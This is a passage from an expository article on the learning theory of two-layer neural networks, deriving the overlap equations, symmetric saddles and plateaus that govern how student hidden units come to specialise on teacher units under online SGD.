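# How hidden units specialise in two-layer neural networks trained by gradient descent

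## Two-layer networks, teachers and students, and the symmetry between hidden units

A two-layer neural network is a function that adds up the outputs of many simple functions of the same input. Each of these simple functions is a *hidden unit*. Unit $k$ has a weight vector $w_k$ of $d$ numbers, one for each component of the input $x$. It computes the weighted sum of the input components, passes that sum through a nonlinear *activation function* $g$, and adds the result to the output with a factor $v_k$, its second-layer weight. A network with $K$ hidden units is therefore the function

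$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\, g\!\left(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right).$$

Dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps the sums at a moderate size when the input has many components. Common activation functions are the ReLU, which is $\max(0,z)$, and two S-shaped curves, tanh and the error function erf. Whatever the activation function, a unit responds to a single direction in input space, called its *feature*.

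Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, in small steps against the gradient of an error. All hidden units contribute to the same sum and reduce the same error, so the set-up does not assign particular features to particular units. The problem of *specialisation* is to explain how the units still come to learn different features.

### A teacher, a student and Gaussian inputs

Theorists study this problem on data with a fully known rule. One two-layer network, the *teacher*, has $M$ hidden units with fixed weights $w^*_m$, and its output $f^*(x)$ is the label of the input $x$. A second network, the *student*, starts from random weights and is trained to fit these labels. The components of each input are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. This distribution is the same in every direction, so any direction that the student picks out must come from the teacher.

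The *population loss* measures the student's error over the whole input distribution:

$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_x\big[(f(x)-f^*(x))^2\big].$$

The factor one half is a convention. Physicists usually call $L$ the generalisation error, and with noiseless labels it is the test error on an unlimited supply of new examples.

Two training rules recur in this literature. *Online SGD* (stochastic gradient descent) takes a new example at every step, moves the weights, and never uses the example again:

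$$w_k \leftarrow w_k-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt d}\,v_k\,g'\!\left(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)\big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)\,x .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and the number of steps equals the number of training examples, $n$. Each step follows the gradient of the population loss on average, but with noise. *Gradient flow* removes this noise by taking the limit of very small steps, in which training becomes the differential equation $dw_k/dt=-\nabla_{w_k}L$. Online SGD is a simplification for tasks such as image classification, where training reuses examples. But Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, consider it close to current practice for large language models, which are trained on most of their inputs only once or twice.

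To simplify further, much of the theory fixes all second-layer weights at the same value, so only the first layer learns. This model is called the *soft committee machine*.

A student is *overparameterised* here if it has more hidden units than its teacher, $K>M$. Elsewhere the word usually means that a network has more parameters than training examples. A network can be overparameterised in one sense but not the other. With $d=1000$, a student with two units has 2000 first-layer weights. If it trains on 500 examples from a two-unit teacher, it has four times as many weights as examples but the same number of units as the teacher. A five-unit student of the same teacher, trained online on a million examples, has far fewer weights than examples but three more units than the teacher. Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*,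 prefer to compare units, because they see little justification for comparing the number of parameters with the number of examples when the functions are nonlinear. Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, use older terms from the physics literature: realizable for $K=M$, over-realizable for $K>M$ and unrealizable for $K<M$.

### Overlaps

A student with thousands of weights is hard to follow weight by weight. Gaussian inputs offer a shortcut. The weighted sums that enter the activation functions of student and teacher are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, so their covariances determine everything about them, and these covariances are the *overlaps*:

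$$R_{im}=\frac{w_i\cdot w^*_m}{d},\qquad Q_{ik}=\frac{w_i\cdot w_k}{d},\qquad T_{nm}=\frac{w^*_n\cdot w^*_m}{d}.$$

The matrix $R$ contains the overlaps between student and teacher units, $Q$ those between student units, and $T$ those between teacher units. In a soft committee machine, the population loss depends on the weights only through these three matrices. For $K=M=2$ and $d=1000$, seven changing numbers (four in $R$, three in $Q$) replace 2000 weights. When $d$ is large and $K$ stays fixed, the overlaps also obey closed differential equations.

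A solution by Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, supplies a numerical example. Their activation function is erf, their teacher vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, and the learning rate is small. For two student and two teacher units their formulas give these values:

| Matrix | Before specialisation | After specialisation |
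|---|---|---|
| $T$ | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
| $R$ | rows (0.41, 0.41) and (0.41, 0.41) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), or the same rows exchanged |
| $Q$ | rows (0.33, 0.33) and (0.33, 0.33) | rows (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

In the middle column every entry of $Q$ is the same, so the two student vectors coincide. Each equals 0.41 times the sum of the two teacher vectors and is at 45 degrees to both. In the last column each student unit has the same weights as one teacher unit and no overlap with the other.

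The student in the middle column is already fairly good. Its loss is about 0.012, compared with 0.33 for a student whose weights are all zero. Some error remains because two identical units respond to only one direction, while the teacher's output depends on two.

### Why equal units stay equal

The last column of the table allows two versions of $R$ because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary. If $\pi$ is any reordering of the units, then

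$$\sum_{k} v_{\pi(k)}\,g\!\left(\frac{w_{\pi(k)}\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)=\sum_{k} v_{k}\,g\!\left(\frac{w_{k}\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

since a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the same identity for units that also have an additive constant inside the activation. This is *permutation symmetry*. A student with as many units as its teacher therefore has at least $K!$ perfect solutions, one for each assignment of student units to teacher units.

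The symmetry has a consequence for training. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights of unit $k$ is

$$\nabla_{w_k}L=\frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\mathbb E\!\left[\big(f(x)-f^*(x)\big)\,v_k\,g'\!\left(\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right)x\right],$$

and the error $f-f^*$ in it is common to all units. Two units with equal $w$ and equal $v$ thus receive equal gradients, take equal steps, and are equal again at the next step, and so on for ever. The argument covers the second-layer weights too, and it covers online SGD, where both units receive the same example. A student that starts with all units identical is no better than a single unit with a larger second-layer weight, however long it trains. This is why training has to begin from random, and hence different, weights.

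In practice, units can come very close to a tie of this kind but do not reach it exactly. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that, under gradient flow on any loss with permutation symmetry, units that start equal stay equal and units that start different never become equal in finite time. The identical rows in the table are therefore a limit. A real student approaching it might have overlaps of 0.4082 and 0.4083, and only that small difference later distinguishes the units.

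### Minimum, saddle and plateau

A *stationary point* is a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero. It is a *minimum* if no small change of the weights lowers the loss, and a *saddle* if some small change does. A *plateau* is a long stretch of the training curve in which the loss barely falls. Saddles often cause plateaus, because the gradient is small near a saddle and gradient descent therefore takes small steps there.

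Şimşek and colleagues illustrate permutation symmetry with a loss for two "units" that consist of one number each:

$$L(w_1,w_2)=\log\!\Big(1+\tfrac12\big[(w_1+w_2-3)^2+(w_1w_2-2)^2\big]\Big).$$

The loss is zero when the numbers add up to 3 and multiply to 2, so its two minima are (1, 2) and (2, 1). If the two numbers must be equal, the loss is lowest at $w_1=w_2=\sqrt[3]{3}\approx1.44$, where it is about 0.01, down from 2.0 at the origin. The gradient is zero there, but the point is a saddle because the product of the two numbers is 2.08, slightly too large, and moving them apart by equal amounts reduces the product without changing the sum.

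Gradient flow on this loss already shows the behaviour of the larger networks. The difference $w_1-w_2$ changes at a rate equal to itself times $(w_1w_2-2)$, divided by a positive number. The two numbers therefore grow more alike while their product is below 2 and separate once it exceeds 2. From a start at 0.1 and 0.2, the difference roughly halves before it begins to grow. It then grows slowly, because near the saddle the approach along the line $w_1=w_2$ is about 78 times faster than the separation away from it. The numbers therefore reach the saddle quickly and stay near it for a long time. Had they started equal, they would both settle at 1.44.

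In a student network the counterpart is the *symmetric saddle*, where all units carry the same average feature and the loss can fall only if they separate. Inoue, Park and Okada, in *On-Line Learning Theory of Soft Committee Machines with Correlated Hidden Units*, attribute the saddles and plateaus of gradient learning to permutation symmetry. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, proved for one small case that the average state is a saddle and not a trap. They showed that with two ReLU student units and two ReLU teacher units at an angle of at most 90 degrees, every stationary point at which both student vectors are nonzero is either a perfect solution or a saddle.

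### Hermite expansions, and why the average comes first

Permutation symmetry guarantees that tied states exist and that training cannot leave an exact tie. It does not explain why units that start far apart should move towards one another. For that one has to split the activation function into parts of increasing complexity. The *Hermite polynomials* are $\mathrm{He}_0=1$, $\mathrm{He}_1=z$, $\mathrm{He}_2=z^2-1$, $\mathrm{He}_3=z^3-3z$, $\mathrm{He}_4=z^4-6z^2+3$ and so on. For a standard Gaussian variable $z$, the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The *Hermite expansion* of $g$ is

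$$g(z)=\sum_{\ell\ge0}\frac{\mu_\ell}{\ell!}\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(z),\qquad \mu_\ell=\mathbb E\big[g(z)\,\mathrm{He}_\ell(z)\big].$$

The table below lists the first coefficients for the ReLU, which *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) gives in this convention. The last column shows each degree's share of the variance of the unit's output.

| Degree | Coefficient $\mu_\ell$ | Value | Share of variance |
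|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ | 0.40 | (constant) |
| 1 | $1/2$ | 0.50 | 73% |
| 2 | $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ | 0.40 | 23% |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | $-1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ | −0.40 | 2% |

Other papers, including *How Does Gradient Descent Learn Features* (2024), divide each coefficient by $\sqrt{\ell!}$, which gives ReLU coefficients of 0.28 at degree 2 and −0.08 at degree 4. The functions erf and tanh are odd, $g(-z)=-g(z)$, so their expansions contain only odd degrees, and the first term after the linear one is cubic.

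The expansion is useful because a weak overlap affects each degree differently. If a student unit and a teacher unit have vectors of squared length $d$ and overlap $R$, the average product of their outputs is $\sum_\ell \mu_\ell^2R^\ell/\ell!$. At a random start $R$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, or about 0.01 for $d=10{,}000$. For the ReLU the linear term is then 0.0025 and the quadratic term 0.000008, about three hundred times smaller. So at first the student learns almost entirely from the linear part of the teacher. In a soft committee machine that part is $\mu_1\sum_m w^*_m\cdot x/\sqrt d$, up to a common factor, which depends on the teacher's vectors only through their sum. Gradient descent therefore pulls every student unit towards the same average direction, and only the higher degrees provide information about single teacher units.

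The *information exponent* of a target that depends on one direction is the lowest degree above zero in its expansion. It is 1 for a single ReLU, erf or tanh unit. Li and colleagues point out that most proofs about feature learning assume an exponent of 2 or more, or remove the linear part from the problem beforehand. These proofs leave out the stage in which the units become alike.

### From the plateaus of the 1990s to wide networks

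Physicists found this stage before it was of much practical interest. They began using statistical physics to study neural networks in the 1980s, first to ask how many patterns a network can store and later to predict how well a student generalises from a teacher's examples (Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues, 2023, *Neural networks*). Most of their results on how training proceeds were for the online setting. Michael Biehl and Holm Schwarze introduced the online analysis of the soft committee machine in 1995, and at about the same time Saad and Solla extended it to any number of hidden units in the student and teacher.

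Saad and Solla's standard example has three student units, three teacher units and a learning rate of 0.1. The loss falls quickly at first, while all three student units turn towards the average of the teacher's vectors. It then stays near 0.02 for a long time. The student units look interchangeable during this plateau, but tiny differences from the random start are growing. Eventually each student unit strengthens its overlap with one teacher unit and loses its overlap with the others, and the loss falls to zero. Saad and Solla drew the initial overlaps from the interval between 0 and $10^{-12}$, a size that random weights would have only for $d$ around $10^{24}$, so their example shows the plateau in an extreme form. The plateau does not depend on that choice. Goldt and colleagues saw the same sequence starting from ordinary random weights, in a single simulated run with four student units,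 four teacher units and 784 inputs.

All of this concerns narrow networks. The number of overlaps grows with the square of the width, from seven with two units on each side to about one and a half million with a thousand. It is unclear in advance whether a wider student would have a shorter or longer plateau. Additional units raise the chance that one starts close to a teacher direction, which might shorten the plateau, but they also create many more ways for units to be tied, which might lengthen it. If there are more student units than teacher units, some must duplicate others or serve another function, and this may or may not harm the test error. With infinitely many student units, every direction is occupied from the start, and it is not obvious that there is still a symmetric stage. If the number of teacher units also grows with the input dimension, each student unit has to match one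 of many teacher units, each of which contributes very little to the label.

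## Equations that follow the overlaps between units

The overlaps describe a student at one moment. Using them to follow training requires a rule that computes the next overlaps from the current ones, without using the weights. For online SGD on Gaussian inputs, such a rule exists when $d$ is large and can be derived in a few lines.

### One training step

Take a soft committee machine with all second-layer weights equal to 1. Write $a_i=w_i\cdot x/\sqrt d$ for the weighted sum that enters student unit $i$ and $b_m=w^*_m\cdot x/\sqrt d$ for the one that enters teacher unit $m$. On the example $x$, the student's output falls short of the label by

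$$e=\sum_{m} g(b_m)-\sum_{j} g(a_j),$$

and one step of online SGD is

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i+\frac{\eta}{\sqrt d}\,\delta_i\,x,\qquad \delta_i=g'(a_i)\,e .$$

To find the effect on $R_{im}$, take the scalar product of both sides with $w^*_m$ and divide by $d$. Since $x\cdot w^*_m=\sqrt d\,b_m$,

$$R_{im}\leftarrow R_{im}+\frac{\eta}{d}\,\delta_i b_m .$$

In $Q_{ik}$ both vectors move, which adds a product of the two steps:

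$$Q_{ik}\leftarrow Q_{ik}+\frac{\eta}{d}\,(\delta_i a_k+\delta_k a_i)+\frac{\eta^2}{d}\,\delta_i\delta_k\,\frac{|x|^2}{d}.$$

Both updates are exact for any $d$. The last factor, $|x|^2/d$, is close to 1 when $d$ is large. At $d=1000$, it typically differs from 1 by 4 or 5 percent.

### Why the overlaps are enough

Each update still depends on the random example, but it changes the overlaps by an amount of order $1/d$, so they hardly move while the student trains on, say, $d/100$ examples. Over that many examples the random parts of the updates largely cancel, leaving the averages of $\delta_ib_m$, $\delta_ia_k$ and $\delta_i\delta_k$ over inputs.

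For given weights, the $a$'s and $b$'s are jointly Gaussian, and their covariances are the overlaps. For two student units this follows because $\mathbb E[x_rx_s]$ is 1 for $r=s$ and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathbb E[a_ia_k]=\frac1d\sum_{r,s}w_{ir}w_{ks}\,\mathbb E[x_rx_s]=\frac{w_i\cdot w_k}{d}=Q_{ik}.$$

The same calculation gives $R$ and $T$. The average of any function of the $a$'s and $b$'s therefore depends only on $Q$, $R$ and $T$.

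With time measured as $t=n/d$, the number of examples per input component, the updates become the *overlap equations*:

$$\frac{dR_{im}}{dt}=\eta\,\mathbb E[\delta_ib_m],$$

$$\frac{dQ_{ik}}{dt}=\eta\,\mathbb E[\delta_ia_k+\delta_ka_i]+\eta^2\,\mathbb E[\delta_i\delta_k].$$

The equations for the overlaps form a closed system because their right-hand sides contain only overlaps. With $K$ student units and $M$ teacher units, there are $KM+K(K+1)/2$ equations for any input dimension $d$, which gives 15 when $K=M=3$.

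The derivation uses online training at one point, to establish that the $a$'s have covariance $Q$. This requires each example to be independent of the current weights. In *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (2019), Goldt, Advani and colleagues stress that this independence holds when each example is seen only once.

### Pull, interaction and noise

Writing out $e$ splits the equation for $R$ into two sums:

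$$\frac{dR_{im}}{dt}=\eta\sum_{n}\mathbb E[g'(a_i)\,b_m\,g(b_n)]-\eta\sum_{j}\mathbb E[g'(a_i)\,b_m\,g(a_j)].$$

The sum over teacher units pulls student unit $i$ towards the teacher. The sum over student units is an interaction term that subtracts what the student already produces, so a teacher direction that other student units cover attracts unit $i$ less. The part of the $Q$ equation proportional to $\eta$ has the same structure.

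The term of order $\eta^2$ comes from the noise in single steps. It appears only in the equation for $Q$, since the teacher's vectors do not move. For $i=k$ it is the mean squared length of a step, and it lengthens the student's vectors, including in directions unrelated to the teacher. If the labels contain random noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the $Q$ equation gains the term $\eta^2\sigma^2\,\mathbb E[g'(a_i)g'(a_k)]$ and the $R$ equation does not change. This explains why, as Goldt and colleagues observed, learning curves with different amounts of label noise look the same for small $\eta$ until the student leaves the plateau.

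They also attributed specialisation itself to the $\eta^2$ terms, but this does not fit the other evidence. Saad and Solla dropped these terms and still found that the tied state is unstable. In *From high-dimensional & mean-field dynamics to dimensionless ODEs* (2023), Arnaboldi, Stephan and colleagues followed ten student units with two teacher units at a small learning rate. All ten first turned towards the average of the two teacher vectors and then split evenly between them. The pull and the interaction are enough to separate the units, although noise can influence which teacher vector each unit turns towards.

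### Explicit formulas for erf units

The averages are Gaussian integrals over at most four variables, however large $d$ is. For the activation function $g(z)=\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$ they have closed forms. The simplest is

$$\mathbb E[g(u)g(v)]=\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,v)}{\sqrt{1+\mathrm{Var}(u)}\sqrt{1+\mathrm{Var}(v)}} .$$

Multiplying out the square in the population loss gives products of two student units, of two teacher units, and of one of each. The loss is therefore

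$$L=\frac1\pi\Big[\sum_{i,k}A(Q_{ik};Q_{ii},Q_{kk})+\sum_{n,m}A(T_{nm};T_{nn},T_{mm})-2\sum_{i,n}A(R_{in};Q_{ii},T_{nn})\Big],$$

where $A(c;p,q)=\arcsin\big(c/\sqrt{(1+p)(1+q)}\big)$ is the arcsine for two weighted sums with covariance $c$ and variances $p$ and $q$.

The equation for $R$ becomes

$$\frac{dR_{im}}{dt}=\frac{2\eta}{\pi(1+Q_{ii})}\Big[\sum_n\frac{T_{mn}(1+Q_{ii})-R_{im}R_{in}}{\sqrt{(1+Q_{ii})(1+T_{nn})-R_{in}^2}}-\sum_j\frac{R_{jm}(1+Q_{ii})-R_{im}Q_{ij}}{\sqrt{(1+Q_{ii})(1+Q_{jj})-Q_{ij}^2}}\Big].$$

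If the teacher's vectors are orthonormal ($T$ is the identity matrix) and the student starts with no overlap with them ($R=0$), the interaction vanishes and unit $i$'s overlaps with the teacher vectors all start growing at the same rate, $0.45\,\eta/\sqrt{1+Q_{ii}}$. The unit therefore turns towards the average direction of the teacher vectors, as the Hermite expansion predicts.

### How closely training follows the equations

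Physicists derived these equations by heuristic arguments in the 1990s. Goldt and colleagues later stated and proved a theorem about them, under four assumptions:

- The inputs are independent standard Gaussian vectors, and any label noise is Gaussian and independent from one example to the next.
- The activation function is bounded, and so are its first two derivatives.
- The initial overlaps are fixed, bounded numbers.
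- $K$, $M$, the noise level and the learning rates stay finite as $d$ grows.

Let $\Omega_n$ be the collection of overlaps after $n$ examples and $\Omega(t)$ the solution of the equations from the same start. For any fixed training time $T_{\max}$,

$$\max_{0\le n\le dT_{\max}}\mathbb E\,\|\Omega_n-\Omega(n/d)\|\le\frac{C(T_{\max})}{\sqrt d},$$

where $C$ depends on the training time but not on $d$. The rate comes from counting steps. One step has a random part of order $1/d$. Over $dT_{\max}$ steps these parts add up like a random walk, to about $\sqrt{dT_{\max}}/d=\sqrt{T_{\max}/d}$. The average step differs from the equations by at most order $d^{-3/2}$, and this adds up to order $T_{\max}/\sqrt d$. A hundredfold increase in $d$ thus makes the bound ten times smaller.

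In *Phase diagram of Stochastic Gradient Descent in high-dimensional two-layer neural networks* (2022), Veiga, Stephan and colleagues repaired gaps in this proof, notably a missing bound on the growth of the squared lengths $Q_{ii}$. Their theorem applies only if the right-hand sides of the equations change at a bounded rate as the overlaps change. This condition fails for ReLU units when two weight vectors point in the same direction. Student vectors come close to this case on the plateau, where they approach one another, and during specialisation, when they approach teacher vectors. The guarantee is therefore strongest for smooth, bounded activations such as erf, and weakest for ReLU during these two stages, which matter most here.

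The equations agree well with simulations at moderate $d$. Goldt and colleagues compared them with single training runs at $d=784$, and Veiga and colleagues at $d=1000$ with eight student and four teacher units. In both cases the simulated losses stayed close to the calculated curves through the plateau and the later fall.

### Learning rate and width

The pull and the interaction are proportional to $\eta$ and the noise to $\eta^2$, so the relative size of the noise depends on the learning rate. It also depends on the width, because Veiga and colleagues divide the network's output by its number of units, $K$, which makes each unit's gradient smaller by a factor of $K$. Per example, the pull and the interaction are then of order $\eta/(Kd)$ and the noise is of order $\eta^2/(K^2d)$. The ratio of the noise to the other two terms is $\eta/K$, and its behaviour as $d$ grows determines the regime.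 The table assumes a student with at least as many units as its teacher.

| $\eta/K$ as $d$ grows | What drives the overlaps | Result with noisy labels | Examples per unit of rescaled time |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls as $d^{-c}$ | pull and interaction | error can fall to zero | $d^{1+c}$ |
| stays constant | pull, interaction and noise | error levels off in proportion to $\eta\sigma^2$ | $d$ |
| grows as $d^{c}$, with $c<1/2$ | noise | $R$ stays at its initial value | $d^{1-2c}$ |
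| grows faster than $\sqrt d$ | no deterministic equations guaranteed | not known from the theory | – |

Saad and Solla's setting, with fixed $\eta$ and $K$, is in the second row. A smaller learning rate removes the residual error but requires more examples. Veiga and colleagues tested this with eight student units and $\eta$ proportional to $d^{-1/2}$. The theory predicts a final error proportional to $d^{-0.5}$, and the fitted exponents at three noise levels were −0.46, −0.49 and −0.50. The fit was rougher for $\eta$ proportional to $d^{-1/4}$, with exponents of −0.20, −0.30 and −0.20 against a prediction of −0.25. For networks whose width grows with $d$, they ran simulations only at $d=100$, which is too small to separate the regimes cleanly. Some runs in the noise-dominated regime still learned about as well as runs with constant $\eta/K$.

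At fixed width there is also a sharp upper limit on the learning rate. For an erf soft committee machine with $K=M$, an orthonormal teacher and noiseless labels, convergence to the perfect solution requires

$$\eta<\eta_{\max}=\frac{\sqrt3\,\pi}{K+3/\sqrt5-1},$$

which is about 2.3 for two units and 1.6 for three. Above this value the noise of the steps makes the perfect solution unstable.

Arnaboldi and colleagues give one error bound that covers the regimes with a deterministic limit. When the output is divided by $K$ and $\eta/K$ stays bounded, the error of the overlap equations is at most $e^{C\tau}\sqrt{\eta/(Kd)}$, where $\tau=n\eta/(Kd)$ measures time. Large $d$, small steps or a wide student can therefore each make the equations accurate.

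When $\eta/K$ is small, the noise term becomes negligible and the remaining equations do not contain $d$. Arnaboldi and colleagues trained students with 5, 10 and 50 inputs from identical initial overlaps, and the losses followed the same curve apart from fluctuations at the end. With Gaussian inputs, the dimension therefore affects gradient flow only through the initial overlaps. When the weights are initialised at random, the overlaps with the teacher are of order $1/\sqrt d$, so a student with more inputs starts closer to the symmetric state.

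### The symmetric fixed point

The equations also give the exact location of the symmetric saddle. Take erf units, $K=M$, an orthonormal teacher and a learning rate so small that the $\eta^2$ term is negligible. Suppose every entry of $R$ equals one number $R$, and every entry of $Q$, including the diagonal, equals one number $Q$. The whole system then reduces to two equations:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\frac{2\eta}{\pi(1+Q)}\left[\frac{1+Q-KR^2}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}}-\frac{KR}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\right],$$

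$$\frac{dQ}{dt}=\frac{4\eta K}{\pi(1+Q)}\left[\frac{R}{\sqrt{2(1+Q)-R^2}}-\frac{Q}{\sqrt{1+2Q}}\right].$$

Rosenow and Kühn (2024) set the same pair as a course exercise in *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning*, with a different scaling of the learning rate.

At a fixed point both brackets vanish. Dividing one condition by the other removes the square roots:

$$\frac{1+Q-KR^2}{R}=\frac{KR}{Q}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q(1+Q)=KR^2(1+Q)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad Q=KR^2 .$$

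This is the squared length of $R$ times the sum of $K$ orthonormal teacher vectors. Substituting $R^2=Q/K$ into the condition from the $Q$ equation gives $(1+Q)^2=2KQ(1+Q)$, or $1+Q=2KQ$. Therefore

$$Q=\frac1{2K-1},\qquad R=\frac1{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}} .$$

For the error, put these values into the arcsine formula. The arguments $Q/(1+Q)$ and $R/\sqrt{2(1+Q)}$ both equal $1/(2K)$. The diagonal teacher terms are $\arcsin\frac12=\pi/6$, and the other teacher terms are zero. What remains is

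$$L=\frac K\pi\left[\frac\pi6-K\arcsin\frac1{2K}\right].$$

These formulas appear in Saad and Solla (1995), who give an error of 0.0203 for three units. The last column of the next table compares the error with $K/6$, the error of a student whose weights are all zero.

| $K=M$ | $Q$ | $R$ | Error | Share of the zero-weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.333 | 0.408 | 0.0116 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 0.200 | 0.258 | 0.0203 | 4.1% |
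| 10 | 0.053 | 0.073 | 0.0745 | 4.5% |

As $K$ grows, the share tends to $1-3/\pi$, or 4.5 percent, which is also the share of an erf unit's output variance that is not linear in its input. A wide tied student has therefore learned little beyond the linear part of the teacher. Veiga and colleagues likewise describe the network at this stage as essentially linear, but they distinguish it from "lazy" training, in which a network behaves linearly because its weights barely change. Here the weights change a great deal, but in the same way for every unit.

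Saad and Solla also solved the case of unequal widths:

$$Q=\frac{M}{K^2}\cdot\frac{M-K^2+\sqrt{K^4-K^2+M^2}}{2M-1},\qquad R=\sqrt{\frac QM}.$$

At this point, a four-unit student learning from a two-unit teacher has $Q=0.068$, $R=0.184$ and an error of 0.0136, slightly worse than the 0.0116 of a two-unit student. Its four identical units have shorter weight vectors than the two-unit student's, so their sum is closer to linear and reproduces less of the teacher's curvature.

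At a finite learning rate the tie is less complete. In Saad and Solla's example with three units and $\eta=0.1$, the overlaps between different student units settled at the predicted 0.2, but the squared lengths $Q_{ii}$ stayed larger by some amount $\Delta$. The surplus belongs to a part of each vector that is perpendicular to all teacher vectors and different for each unit. It raises the plateau's error by approximately

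$$\frac K\pi\sqrt{\frac{2K-1}{2K+1}}\;\Delta ,$$

and it grows with $\eta$. The units on a real plateau thus agree in what they have learned from the teacher but differ in the noise they carry. These perpendicular differences do not favour one teacher unit over another. The state becomes unstable through a different change, in which one overlap in a row of $R$ grows while the others shrink, on a time scale inversely proportional to $\eta$.

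### Where the equations stop working

The theorem applies to fixed $K$, and the equations lose their advantage when the width grows with $d$. If $K=d$, the matrix $Q$ alone has about $d^2/2$ different entries, compared with $d^2$ first-layer weights. Arnaboldi and colleagues call the full system intractable for very wide students even where their error bound still holds, so such networks need other descriptions.

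Reusing examples causes a more basic failure. A step on $x$ changes unit $i$'s weighted sum for that same $x$ by $\eta\,\delta_i|x|^2/d$, or about $\eta\,\delta_i$. For an unrelated input, the change is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. The weights therefore depend noticeably on $x$ when it is used again. Coolen and Saad (2000), in *Dynamics of learning with restricted training sets*, studied training sets whose size is proportional to $d$ and found that the weighted sums on training examples are no longer Gaussian. The overlaps alone then do not determine the averages. Xiong and Saad, in *Noise, Regularizers and Unrealizable Scenarios in On-line Learning From Restricted Training Sets*, used dynamical replica theory, a more elaborate technique from the physics of disordered materials, to obtain closed equations for multilayer networks in this setting.

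The limitation most relevant to specialisation is that the theorem covers only a fixed training time. In the limit of infinite $d$, a random student has exactly $R=0$. With an orthonormal teacher, nothing then distinguishes the teacher units, so each student unit keeps equal overlaps with all of them and, as Veiga and colleagues note, the student never specialises under the equations. A real student can leave this symmetric state because $d$ is finite and its initial overlaps differ by amounts of order $1/\sqrt d$. If these differences grow exponentially, they take a time proportional to $\log d$ to reach order one. At $t=s\log d$, a bound of the form $e^{Ct}/\sqrt d$ becomes $d^{\,Cs-1/2}$, which no longer shrinks with $d$ once $s$ reaches $1/(2C)$. Work on simpler models had established the logarithmic delay by 2022, but Veiga and colleagues left the extension to two-layer networks open.

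It is also hard to predict which student unit will learn which teacher unit. The randomness of the examples shifts the overlaps by about $\sqrt{\eta/d}$, while their initial differences are about $1/\sqrt d$. The initial differences therefore determine the pairing when the learning rate $\eta$ is very small, but the order of the examples can change it when $\eta$ is moderate.

Barber, Saad and Sollich (1996), in *Finite-size effects in on-line learning of multilayer neural networks*, calculated how much such fluctuations matter. For a network with two student units and one teacher unit, they expanded the overlaps in powers of $1/d$ at small $\eta$. When the student units started out clearly different, the correction to the loss stayed below 10 percent for $d$ above about $25\eta$. When they started more alike, which led to a long plateau, the same accuracy required $d$ above about $50{,}000\eta$.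 At $\eta=0.1$, the required number of inputs rises from about 3 to about 5,000. The corrections were largest at the onset of specialisation, and they diverged as the start approached perfect symmetry.

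## Two hidden units followed from start to specialisation

The overlap equations leave a randomly initialised student on the plateau forever in the large-$d$ limit. Li and colleagues instead followed the weight vectors themselves at finite $d$, for two student and two teacher ReLU units under gradient flow from small initial weights. Their two teacher vectors have equal length and an angle $\alpha$ of at most 90 degrees between them, and all second-layer weights are 1. The formulas are simpler if the weights absorb the factor $1/\sqrt d$. A unit then computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(w\cdot x)$, the teacher vectors have length 1, and the overlaps are plain scalar products.

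Two directions in the plane of the teacher vectors organise everything that follows:

$$u_+=\frac{w^*_1+w^*_2}{|w^*_1+w^*_2|},\qquad u_-=\frac{w^*_1-w^*_2}{|w^*_1-w^*_2|}.$$

The first bisects the angle and is the average feature in this example. The second is perpendicular to it. To specialise, the student units have to move apart along $u_-$.

The teacher's output contains a weaker signal about $u_-$ than about $u_+$. Changing the sign of $u_-\cdot x$ swaps the two teacher units and leaves the output unchanged. The output's Hermite expansion therefore contains only even degrees in $u_-\cdot x$, starting at 2, while $u_+\cdot x$ appears at degree 1. This symmetry depends on the teacher's second-layer weights being equal. Unequal weights $c_1$ and $c_2$ would give the output a linear correlation of $\tfrac12(c_1-c_2)\sin(\alpha/2)$ with $u_-\cdot x$, and gradient descent would have a signal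 about the difference between the teacher units from the start.

### The loss in lengths and angles

For ReLU units with Gaussian inputs, the average product of two outputs depends only on the lengths of the two weight vectors and the angle $\theta$ between them. It is the product of the lengths times

$$h(\theta)=\frac{(\pi-\theta)\cos\theta+\sin\theta}{2\pi},$$

which falls from 0.5 at 0 degrees to 0.159 at 90 degrees and to 0 at 180 degrees. Let $r_1$ and $r_2$ be the lengths of the student vectors, $\gamma$ the angle between them, and $\theta_{im}$ the angle between student vector $i$ and teacher vector $m$. The population loss is then

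$$L=\tfrac14(r_1^2+r_2^2)+r_1r_2\,h(\gamma)-\sum_{i}r_i\big[h(\theta_{i1})+h(\theta_{i2})\big]+\tfrac12+h(\alpha).$$

The sum over $i$ is the correlation with the teacher, and the term with $r_1r_2$ is the interaction between the student units. The last two terms add up to the loss at zero weights, which is 0.659 when $\alpha$ is 90 degrees.

### Small weights turn towards the bisector

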